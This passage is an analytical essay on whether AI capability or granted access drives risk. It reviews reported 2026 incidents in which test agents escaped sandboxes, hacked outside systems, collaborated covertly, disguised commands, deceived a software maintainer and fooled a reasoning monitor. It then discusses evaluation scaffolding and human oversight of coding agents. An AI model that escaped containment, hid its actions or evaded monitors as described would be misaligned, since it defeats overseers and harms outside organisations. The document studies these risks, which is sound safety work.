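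The cases differ in how the agents got the access they misused. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet, but they gained access anyway. Anthropic believed it had done the same, but a configuration mistake had left its agents connected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, had given its agents internet access on purpose, and some of them used it against real people.

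### A sealed environment that failed

OpenAI's agents worked in isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software from an internal service that was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet through this service and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In a longer technical report, OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July, agents also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

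OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the agents had discovered a way to communicate. They sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. These figures are approximate. The transcripts were so long that METR left much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

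Hugging Face caught and contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Many of the agents' runs had also ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery only on 19 July, six days after the break-in ended.

OpenAI had earlier chances to stop it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted the company to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the same kind of test but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' activity broke the software service on 4 July. Engineers found that somebody had taken control of the service. They repaired it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face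 breach* (2026) covers these and other signals that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The earlier calculation of repeated attempts assumed that a series of attempts ends once people notice one of them, but at OpenAI the attempts continued after people had noticed several.

That calculation also understates what the agents gained from repeated attempts, because it treats every attempt as starting from nothing. OpenAI's agents left each other passwords and working methods, so a later agent could begin where an earlier one had stopped. In the earlier three-step example, the weak system had a 10% chance at each step, and 20 separate attempts had about a 2% chance of success. If each of 20 agents instead makes one attempt at the next unfinished step and passes on any success, the chance is about 32%. Testing OpenAI's agents one at a time would have missed what they could do as a group. METR found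 that together they achieved things none could have achieved alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The agents seem to have been trying to pass their test rather than to gain power. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program that marked the test worked, while OpenAI says they were looking for solutions. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most of the agents already had an answer that OpenAI's marking program would have accepted, so their effort was pointless.

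Some agents put their own tasks aside and collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group later, which gives some support to MIRI's claim that resources help with almost any goal. A test they couldn't pass honestly was enough to prompt this, even without a grand ambition.

Which agents attacked probably depended on their propensity to do so as well as their capability. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the break-in, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of comparable scale, played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to collaborate. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common, and the training reinforced them. Two models of similar scale may still differ in hacking skill, so the comparison can't separate the effects of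 capability and propensity.

METR also found that some agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents disguised some of their commands, always on a small scale. If more capable systems become better at hiding what they do, people will notice fewer of their attempts, and monitoring will offer less protection than calculated earlier.

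### Access left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Their instructions had described the environment as a simulation with no internet connection. In the most serious case, the models reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, malicious software that a model had published ran on 15 real systems.

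Luck and routine precautions limited the harm. A public software registry automatically removed the malicious software after about an hour, and one model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything, although the earliest of the three cases happened in April.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In a later assessment, it withdrew part of this explanation. Its researchers reran the malicious software case from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged that harm was more likely but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence left no doubt. The mistaken connection gave the models the opportunity, but Anthropic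 now thinks recklessness and biased reasoning also contributed.

The later assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers a hacking exercise run 122 times with seven models. AISI had opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused to approve it. Three days after the activity began, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and shut down every run within an hour.

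On 4 August, AISI and another testing organisation reported further cases of models trying to compromise outside systems. Some of these attempts succeeded, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

The actions in AISI's exercise came from only two of the seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs. The runs were not independent, which weakens the evidence that stronger models go further from the same starting point. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also set up some runs wrongly, so the agents thought they could solve the task only by going outside its limits.

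Calculating reach starts from a list of granted affordances, which helps to separate these failures. Anthropic had the list wrong, and a much weaker model could have benefited from that mistake. AISI had the list right but had not told its agents to leave real people alone. None of those agents tried to break out of the sandbox (the sealed-off computer in which they ran). Only OpenAI's agents defeated a barrier built to contain them, which is the kind of failure the capability view predicts.

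### Cases from the autumn of 2026

In October, about 40 agents searched for confidential records on the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a difficult mathematics test. Trajectory Labs, the company running the agents, had deliberately given them an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's Russian-language account, *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, reports 36,411 requests in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and found the real site again. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

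In another incident at OpenAI, an internal research model tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's usual network route had failed, Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions*. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

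The same article cites the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August. The previous peak was 10.5 a day in March. That is more than 300 incidents a month, so most were presumably minor. The count would also rise if people used more agents, or if the Hugging Face attack had led them to look for incidents and report more of them.

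### Tests of network attacks and self-replication

Researchers can test whether capability widens access by giving successive models the same starting point, telling them to attack, and comparing how far they get. Because the models are following instructions, the results depend less on what they are inclined to do. Incidents are a poor test because nobody holds the starting conditions constant.

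AISI tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model attacks on its own over many steps. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. About a month later, a newer version completed it in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The newer version was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

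Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get six or more of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement was real.

In a long attack, small gains in reliability at each step produce large gains in overall success. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model that completed the range 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. To complete it 60% of the time, the model would need to succeed at each step about 98.4% of the time, a difference that an evaluator looking at single steps might hardly notice.

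These tests support the claim that more capable models can gain more from the same access, at least when they start with tools and a network to attack. They are weaker evidence about networks with alert defenders, where a model that fails four attempts in ten might not get a second attempt.

AISI has also tested the skills a model would need for self-replication, meaning copying itself to other computers and continuing to run there. These skills matter because developers can't withdraw access from a copy running on somebody else's machine. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. AISI cautions that the tests are simpler than real conditions and that passing them does not mean a model could replicate itself in the world.

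This is partly because a real attempt would have to combine several skills. If self-replication took five steps and a model had a 60% chance at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. The copies would then have to survive while people tried to find them and shut them down.

### Persuasion as a way to gain access

Developers can remove a system's network connection or software services, but people must read its output to learn much from it. Persuasion is therefore the main way for a text-only system to gain further access. Yudkowsky's AI-box games suggested that persuasion might work, but they were too few and too secret to show how often.

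In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor defend their prediction that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest or at forecasting events such as elections.

Alexander objected that evolution had not pushed people to the limit of such abilities, so a machine should be able to do much better. Narayanan and Kapoor answered, as they had in the wider dispute, that people improve along with their tools.

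Contests between AI systems and debate champions or professional canvassers could test whether trained people can keep up with AI at persuasion. If the AI systems reliably won the debates or raised more money, that would be strong evidence that trained people can't keep up, since better-trained people would be hard to find.

Such contests would not directly test the narrower prediction about self-interest, because a person can be won over in a debate without losing anything. A donation is a closer test because it costs money, but people often give because they care about the cause and are glad afterwards that they did. Someone who let an AI system out of its restrictions would be breaking an employer's rules and perhaps endangering everyone, including themselves.

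In a direct test, researchers would pay people to refuse a request while AI systems and trained human persuaders tried to change their minds. The participants would know that they'd lose the money if they agreed and that the persuader might be lying. To match Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, the human persuaders could also work in teams and use software.

Even if the prediction is correct, it offers limited reassurance. Human fraudsters already persuade people to hand over their savings and employees to reveal passwords. An AI system no more persuasive than a skilled fraudster could do the same, and it could talk to far more people. If it succeeded with one person in a thousand, it would have a 0.6% chance of persuading at least one of six researchers, but a 63% chance of persuading at least one of a thousand users. Most users couldn't release the system, but some could give it money or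 an account.

An AI system that was more persuasive than human experts might still fail to persuade a careful gatekeeper. If canvassers persuaded 2% of people and an AI system persuaded 6%, the other 94% would still refuse. Laboratories could also choose gatekeepers who were unusually hard to persuade and require two of them to agree.

One of the summer's incidents was a real attempt to gain access. The agent in AISI's exercise invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of the software project, and when someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused. AISI was only partly reassured, because in several cases there was no technical barrier and only human vigilance had stood in the way.

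AI systems can also persuade other AI systems. When Anthropic checked whether its new monitors would have caught its models' break-ins, the kind that reads a model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was only a simulation. Kraus's proposal to have cheap models read a more capable system's writing could fail in this way. However, another set of monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

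### How much the incidents prove

No known case shows that capability alone can take a system from minimal to dangerous access. OpenAI's agents came closest, because they overcame a real barrier. But they could run programs, install software and keep trying for days. OpenAI had also started tens of thousands of them and told them to hack something. The six researchers' text-only model has none of these advantages.

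A defender of the granted-power view can also point out that better isolation was possible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if its test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI removed the software service from that research environment, and it could have done this sooner. The agents would have been somewhat less useful, since they need software for many tasks.

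The best evidence for the capability view comes from OpenAI's attempt to repair the service and keep using it. Engineers closed the openings they knew about, and the agents found new ones within days. This suggests that people can't rely on foreseeing every way out of a complicated system. It doesn't show that a much simpler restriction, such as limiting the system to a ten-bit answer, would also fail.

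The outcomes also varied with the strength of the defence, as the balance view predicts. Hugging Face detected its intruders and the software maintainer recognised the attempted deception, but the companies that Anthropic's models broke into did not notice. Anthropic says its models used only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so ordinary precautions might have kept them out.

More capable models don't always misuse access more often. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, the model took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models always first stated, correctly, that they were in a simulation. Still, it suggests that training can make models less likely to misuse access even as they become more capable,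 though such training doesn't reduce what they could do if they tried.

We know only about the cases that somebody found, so we can't tell from them how often agents exceed their access. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, and a system better at hiding its activity might never be noticed. The known cases therefore probably underrepresent the most skilful attempts.

None of the incidents threatened irreversible harm, because the companies could replace stolen passwords and rebuild their servers. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and one of the independent investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last warning shot we get.

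The incidents show that the access a system is given is a poor measure of the access it has. If a regulator had asked OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026 whether the agents in their sealed tests could reach the internet, both companies would probably have said no, and both would have been wrong. An inspector would have learned more by telling a capable model to look for a way out under close supervision, but would have to repeat the test for each new model. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

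## Tools, scaffolding and computing budget

Every capability test gives a model a way to read the task and answer it, perhaps a command line, and a limited time to work. The test measures only what the model did with those tools and that budget, and changing them can affect the score as much as replacing the model with its successor. Nobody can test absolute capability directly, because it covers every set of affordances a model might have. This is a problem for the chart of capability and affordances, which assumed that an evaluator could measure a system's capability without knowing its affordances.

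### What scaffolding does

On its own, a language model only turns one piece of text into another. It can't run a program it has written, and it loses track of anything that is no longer in the text it is working from. Scaffolding makes up for this by running the model in a loop. Suppose a model has to repair a faulty program:

1. The model writes a command, such as one that runs the program. The scaffolding carries it out and shows the model the result.
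2. When the conversation gets too long, the scaffolding replaces the older part with a summary, or lets the model keep notes in a file.
3. The scaffolding may split the task, so that one copy of the model looks for the fault while another writes tests.
4. If a repair fails, the scaffolding sends back the error message and the model tries again.
5. If there are several possible repairs, the scaffolding checks them and submits the one that passes the most tests.

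Letting the model run commands gives it access it did not have before. The other steps mostly organise work that a good enough model could organise for itself.

### Measuring improvements in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, looked for a common unit in which to compare such improvements. They asked how much more computing power developers would have to spend on training to get the same gain. The calculation has four steps:

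1. Measure how well a model trained with an amount of compute C performs without the improvement.
2. Measure how well it performs with the improvement.
3. Estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to perform that well without it.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the "compute-equivalent gain".

One of their examples is Toolformer, a small language model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. The compute-equivalent gain on those questions was therefore more than 20, although teaching the model to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the original training compute. On translation the gain was 1, meaning no improvement, even though one of the tools was a translator.

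These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. The method requires two efficiently trained models from the same family, but Toolformer and GPT-3 come from different families. A large gain can also mean only that extra training does little to improve scores on a particular test. One of their estimates for mathematics was 1.2 million, and they acknowledge that some of their figures are implausibly high.

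Scaffolding caused a deeper problem. Another group had connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment so that it could synthesise chemicals. A model without equipment can't do this, so no amount of training compute would give the same result, and C′ does not exist. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for many kinds of scaffolding. Where they could give one, the gain required extra compute each time the model was used. A scaffold called LATS, which explores several solutions and learns from failed ones, enabled GPT-3.5 to beat GPT-4 on a programming test, even though GPT-4 had taken roughly ten times as much compute to train. But LATS used about 80 times as much compute on each problem as asking the model once.

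They also did not know how these gains would change as models improved. More recent experiments address this by holding a model fixed and changing what surrounds it.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. A system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September 2026.

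Neither harness gave Astra extra information about the games. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one move to the next, and compacted long conversations so that Astra could keep using its earlier work. OpenAI built these features for its own models.

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000, so the Provider Adapter's higher score did not come from using more compute.

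ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The Provider Adapter score shows how well a model performs with the features its developer intended it to have. The Standard score is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter score is more useful for judging danger, because someone who wanted to misuse a model would choose the set-up that worked best.

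Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored with the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%.

GPT-5.6 Sol is an example of how far one model's scores can vary. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic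 Agents*, later gave the same model a command line and a file system, and then scaffolding written specially for the games.

| Set-up for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Score on the 25 public games | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, which discards private reasoning | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| Private reasoning kept and old messages summarised | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| General coding agent with a command line and files | 89.6% | Rodionov |
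| Scaffolding written for these games | 97.9% | Rodionov |

OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are better than their scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra also suggest this. The two teams' tests may also differ in ways the table doesn't show. Even so, a reader who knew only the first figure would have badly underestimated the model.

### How scores rise with the computing budget

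Developers also decide how much compute a model may use while it works. Evaluators usually measure this in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. A larger budget lets a model work longer on one attempt or make more attempts.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of hacking skill that the institute ran alongside similar ones by the security company Irregular. Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens.

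AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. On average, its success rate rises by about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If that continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to succeed half the time. AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60, so a run 13 times as large might cost up to $800. An attacker who needs one success could easily afford that, while the thousands of runs an evaluator needs would be expensive.

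Budgets also affect estimates of the length of task a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On its hacking tasks, the best models reached about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

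Extra compute doesn't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the usual budgets for several tests with much larger ones:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
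| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Results differ widely between models, which the averages don't show, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any of a model's answers was right, even when the model couldn't identify which one, so the scores are higher than a user relying on the final answer would see. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro is small partly because its usual budget is already large.

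Extra compute also helps more when models get feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when researchers told models whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 when they didn't. AISI finds that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Hackers get such feedback from their targets, since a password either works or doesn't. Tests with small budgets may therefore underestimate a model's hacking skill more than its medical judgement. Hacking skill could help a model gain access, though medical judgement probably couldn't.

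### Why a low score does not set a limit

A test result is a model's score with a particular set of tools and computing budget. If the model always made the best use of what it had, more tools or tokens could never lower its score, because it could ignore the extras. Each result would then be a lower bound, not an upper bound, on what the model could score with more.

Extra help sometimes makes real models perform worse. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026), an agent entered in past machine-learning competitions earned a medal 55.7% of the time. With three copies that could message each other, the rate fell to 33.3%. Rodionov found that practice levels lowered GPT-5.5's scores on a set of mazes. An evaluator therefore can't find a model's limit by giving it every tool at once, because the tools themselves might lower its score.

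A low score is still useful if the model will only ever run with the tools and budget used in the test. For example, a company that gives its customer-service model no command line can learn something from a test without one. But the score then supports a claim only about that deployment, not about the model in general, and only if the restrictions hold. Restrictions can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents gained an internet connection during a test they had started without one.

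This complicates any rule that uses a capability score to place systems in the critical regime. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall above or below a 50% threshold depending on who wrote its scaffolding. A model's computing budget is also an affordance that people can withhold. A developer could limit a hacking agent to 2 million tokens as well as disconnect it from the internet, although an agent that gained access to other computers might escape both limits.

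### Do better models absorb the gains?

One reply is that this problem will shrink. As models learn to plan, take notes and check their own work, they should need less help from scaffolding, and simple tests should reveal most of what they can do.

Much of the recent evidence supports the first part of this reply. Brilliantov and colleagues started with a model that could only write programs as text, and added the parts of a typical research scaffold in stages. Letting the model run commands and edit files made by far the biggest difference. Adding elaborate search methods and teams of agents after that brought no statistically significant improvement. They also compared their simple agent with four specialised systems, and none did significantly better when all five used the same strong model. With a smaller model, one specialised system had a higher average, but the difference was within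 the margin of error.

Programming tests give similar results. METR found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that the companies' own coding scaffolds did not beat its default ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Brilliantov and colleagues ran one model with 35 successive releases of a coding scaffold and report no significant improvement, but they used only 50 tasks, so they could have missed a small gain.

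The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults. The developer's own scaffold beat a minimal one by 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison isn't controlled, and Gemini 3 Pro comes from a different company than the other two models.

High scores also leave less room for improvement. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three scaffolds changed the scores of two strong models by 0.9 and 1.7 points, and a weaker model's score by 7.5. But the strong models solved about 96–98% of the tasks with every scaffold, so no scaffold could have raised their scores much.

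Rodionov's specialised scaffolding added 25.6 points for the weakest combination of model and effort setting, and only 8.3 for the strongest. But the strongest combination was only 10.4 points short of a perfect score without it, so the scaffolding removed about 79% of that shortfall, compared with 35% for the weakest combination. Rodionov cautions that the specialised scaffolding also used more compute, which may explain part of the benefit.

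Scaffolding still matters on newer and harder tasks. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) tests whether agents can improve other language models. One model gained an average of 4.3 points with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, 2.6 with Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.2 with a third scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (2026), an earlier test of the same kind, found only one case in which an open-source scaffold matched a developer's own. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.3% with the open-source scaffold and 17.1% with Anthropic's.

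Scaffolding can also save money without raising the score. In *LoLBench* (2026), a test on large software systems, Claude Opus 5 solved 14 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but with the minimal one it cost 2.8 times as much and generated five times as many tokens. On a tight budget, it would probably have solved fewer tasks with the minimal scaffold.

Better models seem to need less help organising their work, at least in programming and machine learning. Their need for access has not shrunk in the same way, because a model can't learn to have a command line; someone has to provide it. In Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, a command line helped more than any other addition, and the strong models they tested gained dramatically from it. Newer models also gain more from large computing budgets, the opposite of what the reply predicts. McFadyen and colleagues found that the advantage of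 newer models usually grew with the budget and came largely from solving harder tasks.

When a model absorbs the functions of its scaffolding, it can also become easier to misuse. If a model needs elaborate scaffolding to be dangerous, anyone who wants to misuse it must first build that scaffolding. Once the model can organise its own work, a command line and a sufficient budget may be enough. A test without the command line would then miss even more of what the model could do.

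### Reporting a curve

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by reporting how the score changes with tools and budget. They might test a model with text only, with a command line, and with a command line and a simulated network, each with limits of 2, 10 and 50 million tokens. With 100 tasks and five attempts at each, this would take 4,500 runs. At $10 a run, roughly AISI's average with a limit of 50 million tokens, the runs would cost $45,000.

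Running the same tests on successive models would also help show whether more capable models gain more access from the same starting point, as the capability view predicts.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* already labels the two harnesses and connects the scores of the same model at different reasoning levels. AISI now tests models at several budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more compute no longer lets a model complete harder tasks.

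McFadyen and colleagues provide a simple check for whether a curve has levelled off. They take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to points per tenfold increase:

g = (S(b) − S(b/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

They count a curve as nearly flat if g is below 1. If a model scores 40% with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, g is about 10, and the evaluator has stopped too early. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models they examined were still above the threshold at 50 million tokens.

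A flat curve doesn't prove there is a limit either, because it may level off only for the scaffolding the evaluator used. Someone may later write better scaffolding, including outsiders once they have access to the model. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. It is hard to know how large the buffer should be. A developer that had allowed for GPT-5.6 Sol doubling its official score on the public games would have prepared for about 27%, but the same model reached 98%.

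## Why people give more capable systems more autonomy

People decide which tools a model gets and how long it may run unattended, and they gain more by giving a capable model more tools and time than by giving them to a weak one. So although capability and granted power can vary independently, more capable systems may be given more power in practice. Capability would then matter even if the danger comes from granted power, because it changes how much power people are willing to grant.

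Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that more danger can be expected from more capable AI partly because it will be given more work, more ways to act and less supervision. More capable systems may also be more likely to deceive their developers undetected, and they are better at escaping control. According to Redwood, people keep AI out of high-stakes work today mostly because it isn't capable enough to be worth using there. Once it is, companies will probably run it autonomously on a massive scale, because that will be very productive as long as the AI isn't misaligned.

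Redwood guesses that if a company took no special precautions against hidden misalignment, an AI that tripled the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The figure rises to 5% for AI that speeds up research tenfold, and to 25% for AI that fully automates it. Redwood calls these numbers very uncertain, and they combine all its reasons for the increase, so they don't isolate the effect of delegation. Delegation alone would not be enough for a takeover, because an AI that escaped from even the most reckless company would still have to outcompete humanity.

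### When checking stops paying for itself

An invented example shows why a company might supervise a more reliable system less. Suppose an AI agent makes changes to the company's software. An employee can check each change before it takes effect, which costs c and catches every error. An error that nobody catches costs the company L. If a share e of the changes contain errors, leaving a change unchecked costs the company eL on average, so it saves money by no longer checking when

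e < c/L.

With c = $20 and L = $1,000, the company stops checking once the error rate falls below 2%.

Errors may also hurt people outside the company. Suppose each error costs outsiders $100,000, perhaps because it exposes their medical records. Checking would then be worthwhile for society as long as the error rate was above $20/$101,000, or about 0.02%. At an error rate of 1%, the company saves an average of $10 on each change it leaves unchecked, while outsiders lose an average of $1,000.

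Greater capability lowers the error rate, e, but it can also change the cost of checking, c, and the loss from an error, L. Complicated work takes people longer to check, which raises c. If checking a change took most of a day and cost $500, the company would save money by not checking, even if almost half the changes contained errors. But a company may also give a better system more important jobs, which raises L and gives the company a reason to keep checking.

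The company also has to estimate the error rate. If it checked about 150 changes in a row and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 2%, at a cost of $3,000. To be equally confident that the rate was below 0.02%, it would have to check about 15,000 changes without finding an error, which would cost $300,000. The company will therefore know that checking no longer pays for itself long before anyone knows that outsiders would be safe without it. It would learn little from even 15,000 good results if the system behaved well only because it expected people to check.

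### How people supervise coding agents

Some of the best evidence on supervision comes from programming. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and with Claude models that other companies had built into their software. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. New users did so in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used Claude Code about 750 times did so in over 40%.

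Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns versus 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong. Because this change came with experience, autonomy can rise even if the model stays the same. Selection may explain part of the difference, since people who dislike giving an agent so much freedom may stop using it long before their 750th session.

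The longest 0.1% of turns lasted under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, before declining somewhat. The median stayed at around 45 seconds. Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, and infers that better models were not the only cause. The lack of jumps is weak evidence for this, since users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do.

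When Anthropic staff used Claude Code, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This fits the invented example, though staff may have intervened less simply because there was less to correct.

In other companies' software, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the AI's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, even though more can probably go wrong on a complex task. Complex tasks have more steps to approve, so supervising them takes more work.

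Human checks are also much less reliable than the invented example assumes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were in a general coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced a routine approval request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

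If a check catches only a share q of errors, it is worth making only while the error rate is above c/(qL). With q = 13.6%, the threshold in the invented example rises from 2% to about 15%. A company that discovered how few errors its checks caught would have good reason to stop checking much sooner, and outsiders would lose less protection than they might have thought.

Anthropic's alternative is an automated check, which blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

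The testers weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers let agents run longer. But its records of ordinary use suggest similar habits. Users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action, though they rejected 39% of the plans Claude asked them to approve.

In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps. Agents gained autonomy because a person no longer had to approve each step, but they may also have become safer. In sessions that Anthropic had flagged for review, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for was more than twice as common with manual approval as with the automated check.

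The drawback is that every user depends on the same automated check. A dangerous command that gets past it at one company will probably get past it everywhere, whereas if a tired employee approves such a command, an employee at another company might still refuse a similar one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Delegation inside an AI company

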